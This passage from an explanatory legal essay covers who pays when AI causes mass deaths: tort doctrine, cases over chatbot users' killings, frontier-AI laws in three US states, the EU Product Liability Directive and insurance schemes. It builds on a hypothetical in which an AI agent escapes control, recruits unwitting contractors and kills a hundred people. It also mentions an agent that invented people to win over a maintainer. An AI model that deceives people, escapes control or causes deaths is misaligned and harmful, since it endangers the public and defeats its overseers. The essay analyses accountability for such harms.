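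Courts also have to decide how precisely the developer must have foreseen the harm. They usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but judges have some freedom in how broadly they describe it, and a broader description favours the victims. Nobody could have predicted that a particular agent would persuade a particular technician to help it kill. But a developer might well have predicted that agents would recruit people, particularly after the UK AI Security Institute reported that one had invented several people to win over a software maintainer.

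The use of unwitting contractors is unlikely to free the developer from liability. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it away to protect themselves and their goods, and it exploded in Scott's face and cost him an eye. The court still held Shepherd liable. A contractor who carries a crate without knowing its purpose has made even less of a choice than those two people did.

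The agent's own decision to kill probably wouldn't relieve the developer of liability either. An intervening act is usually human, and a court would be more likely to treat the agent's behaviour as a fault in what the developer released.

More helpers don't necessarily reduce what the developer owes. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, each wrongdoer who helps cause a single harm owes the victims the full damages and has to seek reimbursement from the other wrongdoers for their shares. Many American states have limited this rule, so a developer there might pay only its own percentage of some losses. If a jury in such a state assigned most of the blame to three contractors who knew the plan but couldn't pay, the victims' relatives could lose most of the compensation for those losses.

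### Killings by chatbot users

Several cases raise the question of whether a user's crime frees the company that made his chatbot from liability. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusion that she was plotting against him. The claim resembles the theory that a chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, but the estate has to prove that a defective or careless design helped to cause a killing, not that anyone besides Soelberg intended one.

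Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A year later, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI because the man accused of the shooting had used ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him widely available factual information and had not encouraged violence.

The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people, raises the problem of foreseeability most directly. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. The family of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026.

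OpenAI could hardly argue that it never imagined this user might be violent. It has a better argument that it had no duty to intervene, because the law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. There are exceptions, such as *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can assess one threat at a time, while a company with hundreds of millions of users would send the police many false alarms if it had the same duty.

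When Florida opened its criminal investigation in April 2026, no court had held a chatbot maker liable for a killing by a user. In the nearest precedent, a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her case against Character.AI in May 2025 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, including her claim that the app was a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case established little about what a jury would decide.

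The killer in each of these shootings and in Greenwich knew what he or she was doing, which gives the developer its best chance of relying on an intervening act. If that defence fails in these cases, a developer could hardly expect it to succeed where an agent has used unwitting contractors. Success in these cases would not settle whether the defence also applies to unwitting contractors.

### Human oversight as a dividing line

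California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In all three laws, human involvement helps determine which dangers developers must plan for. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage.

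The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or engage in certain harmful conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in the words of a California State Assembly committee analysis. That conduct must be a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder if a human did it.

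Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical" to the other two. A single event that killed a hundred people would pass the threshold in all three states, but a hundred separate incidents with one death each might not, even if the same agent had planned them all.

A killing probably still falls within the definition if the agent carries it out through unwitting contractors. They act in the physical world, but they don't oversee or supervise the agent, and they can't meaningfully intervene in a plan they don't know about. Killing through innocent people would also be murder if a human did it. A helper who knows the purpose but only follows instructions arguably doesn't supervise the agent either, but one who chooses the targets and approves each step does.

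A mass killing can therefore fall outside the definition if a human supervised the agent. If people directed an AI as closely as the GTG-1002 operators did, and used it to cause a blackout that killed a hundred patients, the agent would have acted under human oversight, would not have helped with any of the listed weapons, and might never have evaded its user's control. The developer would have had no clear duty under these laws to plan for the attack, although the patients' families could still sue for negligence.

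### New York's two versions

New York initially proposed a looser test than the absence of meaningful oversight. A 2025 draft of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, printed by the State Senate, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Apart from weapons, the definition covered conduct with "limited human intervention". An agent that stopped for human approval only at the main steps, as Claude did for GTG-1002, might have met that test.

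The draft also said that harm inflicted by an intervening human actor did not count as the developer's unless the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". An agent would probably have met that test by giving a murderer a workable plan, but not by giving him trivial help such as correcting his spelling.

The legislature later made the test harder to meet. By October 2025 the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That favours developers, because a massacre is rarely the probable result of releasing a model that millions of people use harmlessly, even if it is foreseeable.

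Governor Kathy Hochul signed a final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Act now follows California's definition and no longer has the clause on intervening actors. Instead, it leaves a large developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The developer can therefore try to blame the contractors, but the Act does not specify how a court should respond.

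| | 2025 draft | Version in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Human involvement | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Harm by another person | Excluded unless the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | No special exclusion; the developer may blame others |
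| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Largest penalty | 10 million dollars, then 30 million | 1 million dollars, then 3 million |

These penalties go to the state, and victims can't sue for a breach of the Act. But the Act doesn't change their existing rights, so they can still bring a negligence claim. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the relatives could use that document as evidence. If it describes how the company's agent might escape control, the company will find it hard to convince a jury that the escape was unforeseeable.

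### The dispute in Illinois

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill in Illinois that would have limited those negligence claims. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for critical harms unless it had caused them "intentionally or recklessly", rather than just carelessly. In return, it would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on its tests when it released the model. It could have skipped those steps if it had evaluated a similar model before and didn't reasonably foresee any material difference in the risks.

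The bill set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage. Ordinary negligence law would have applied if an agent killed 99 people and did little other damage, but the liability shield could have protected the developer from all the claims if the agent killed 100.

Where no weapon of mass destruction was involved, the shield in SB 3444 also required that there be "no meaningful human intervention" in the conduct, so a developer would have been safest if its agent had killed without anyone's help. The bill left out the words "oversight" and "supervision", which in the enacted laws suggest control over the agent. The relatives could therefore have argued that forty contractors carrying crates were a meaningful human intervention, and that the developer had lost its protection. The developer would have had to reply that the contractors'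 involvement wasn't meaningful.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described this as a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. OpenAI said such laws would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill was consistent with avoiding a patchwork, since it would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

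Anthropic opposed it, arguing that developers should be accountable for harm as well as open about their precautions. It backed SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which had no shield. That bill would have barred large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and required them to hire an outside auditor every year. However, its largest penalty was $1 million per violation, which would come to $10,000 per victim if a single violation led to a hundred deaths.

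The legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Anat Lior, who had both earlier argued for more liability, criticised the shield proposed in SB 3444. Weil wants developers to bear the cost of the risks they create, so that they have a financial reason to reduce them. Lior has compared an AI system to an employee, whose employer must pay for harm done on the job even if the employer was careful. SB 3444 would instead have removed liability for carelessness in the cases where carelessness could kill the most people.

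A defender of the bill could answer that the threat of ruin might stop companies from releasing useful models, and that regulators learn more from published protocols than from a lawsuit ten years later. The second point is a reason to require protocols, but a company can publish one and still be liable if it is careless.

SB 3444 missed its committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 3261 had not passed either chamber by mid-May (FastDemocracy, *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, 2026). Illinois instead adopted SB 315, and Capitol News Illinois (2026) covered the signing event on 6 July.

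Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire auditors until 2028. It includes the outside audits that SB 3261 proposed, but not that bill's ban on unreasonably risky models. It has no liability shield and preserves victims' existing rights in nearly the same words as New York's law.

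### Defective software in Europe

The European Union has gone further towards making developers pay. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people, or the families of those killed, must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but they don't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

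Under Article 13, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the company's liability to the victim is not reduced. The directive's explanatory recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product's security. A knowing helper would be in much the same position as the hacker, so the developer would have to pay the relatives in full and then try to recover some of the money from the helper.

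The victims could still recover damages only if the product was defective. An agent that kills people against its user's wishes is clearly defective, because it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. It is harder to call a model defective when it answered a harmless question from someone who turned out to be a murderer. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. If an agent killed a hundred people late in its tenth year, their relatives might have only weeks to start a case, unless the developer had substantially modified the agent after its release.

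### The three versions compared

The table covers a case in which the user gave the agent an innocent task and the developer was careless but not reckless. It uses Illinois's SB 315 to represent all three state laws. These laws set out what developers must plan for and report, but not who compensates the victims.

| How the hundred people died | American negligence law | Illinois SB 315 | EU directive |
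|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used software alone | Developer liable if this kind of harm was foreseeable | Covered | Developer liable if the agent was defective |
| Unwitting contractors did the physical work | Much the same, because innocent helpers rarely break the chain | Probably covered, because the contractors did not supervise the agent | The same; the contractors' part does not reduce the sum |
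| One knowing helper did the physical work | Less certain; depends on whether such a crime was foreseeable | Probably covered if he only followed instructions; less clear if he directed the agent | The same, if a defect and the helper both contributed |

The number of helpers makes little difference in any column. What a helper knew matters most under American negligence law and hardly at all under the directive.

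### Who could pay

If damages were 10 million dollars per death, a hundred deaths would cost a billion dollars. A large technology company could pay that, and insurers could cover much of it. A million deaths would cost 10 trillion dollars, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. No developer could pay that. Because a company can't pay more than it owns, it has no further financial reason to avoid a disaster larger than one that would already bankrupt it.

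Past disasters suggest that victims would receive far less than those sums. Union Carbide paid 470 million dollars in 1989 to settle claims over the Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people. After the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance and set up a public fund, which paid out about 7 billion dollars. The fund paid an average of about 2 million dollars per death. American taxpayers thus paid most of the compensation that the airlines' insurance might not have covered.

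Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for developing and releasing advanced AI, together with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also have courts award them when an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate, so that developers pay before such a catastrophe happens.

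His idea can be put as a simple calculation. If a catastrophe with loss *H* has probability *q*, and a smaller accident that reveals the same danger has probability *r*, the developer bears the full expected cost of the catastrophe when the punitive damages for the smaller accident are

*D* = *q* × *H* / *r*.

Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, which would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident first, the damages for that accident should be $10 billion, so that the expected damages are also $1 billion. A developer that anticipated this liability would have reason to spend up to that much on removing the danger.

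American courts would resist an award of that size. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, Weil's approach would call for a hundred times that amount. A jury would also have to estimate *q* and *r*, and experts disagree about such probabilities by factors of a thousand or more. Legislators might overcome the legal obstacle, but better estimates would require research that nobody has yet done.

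The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first, which people survive and can trace to the developer. If an agent behaves well until it can kill on a vast scale, no such case will reach court beforehand. Warnings do sometimes occur, however. The Hugging Face attack revealed a danger without doing much damage.

Because a developer might go bankrupt before paying 10 billion dollars, Weil would also require liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Insurers could inspect companies' safeguards and charge careless companies more. They might also refuse to cover the riskiest models, which would prevent their release where insurance was compulsory.

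The United States has a similar system for nuclear power. Operators must buy private insurance and agree to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion, enough to pay for 1,600 deaths at $10 million each. Insurers could plausibly cover an AI agent that killed a hundred people, with or without human help. For a million deaths, insurance would be useful mainly because insurers could carry out inspections and refuse coverage beforehand.
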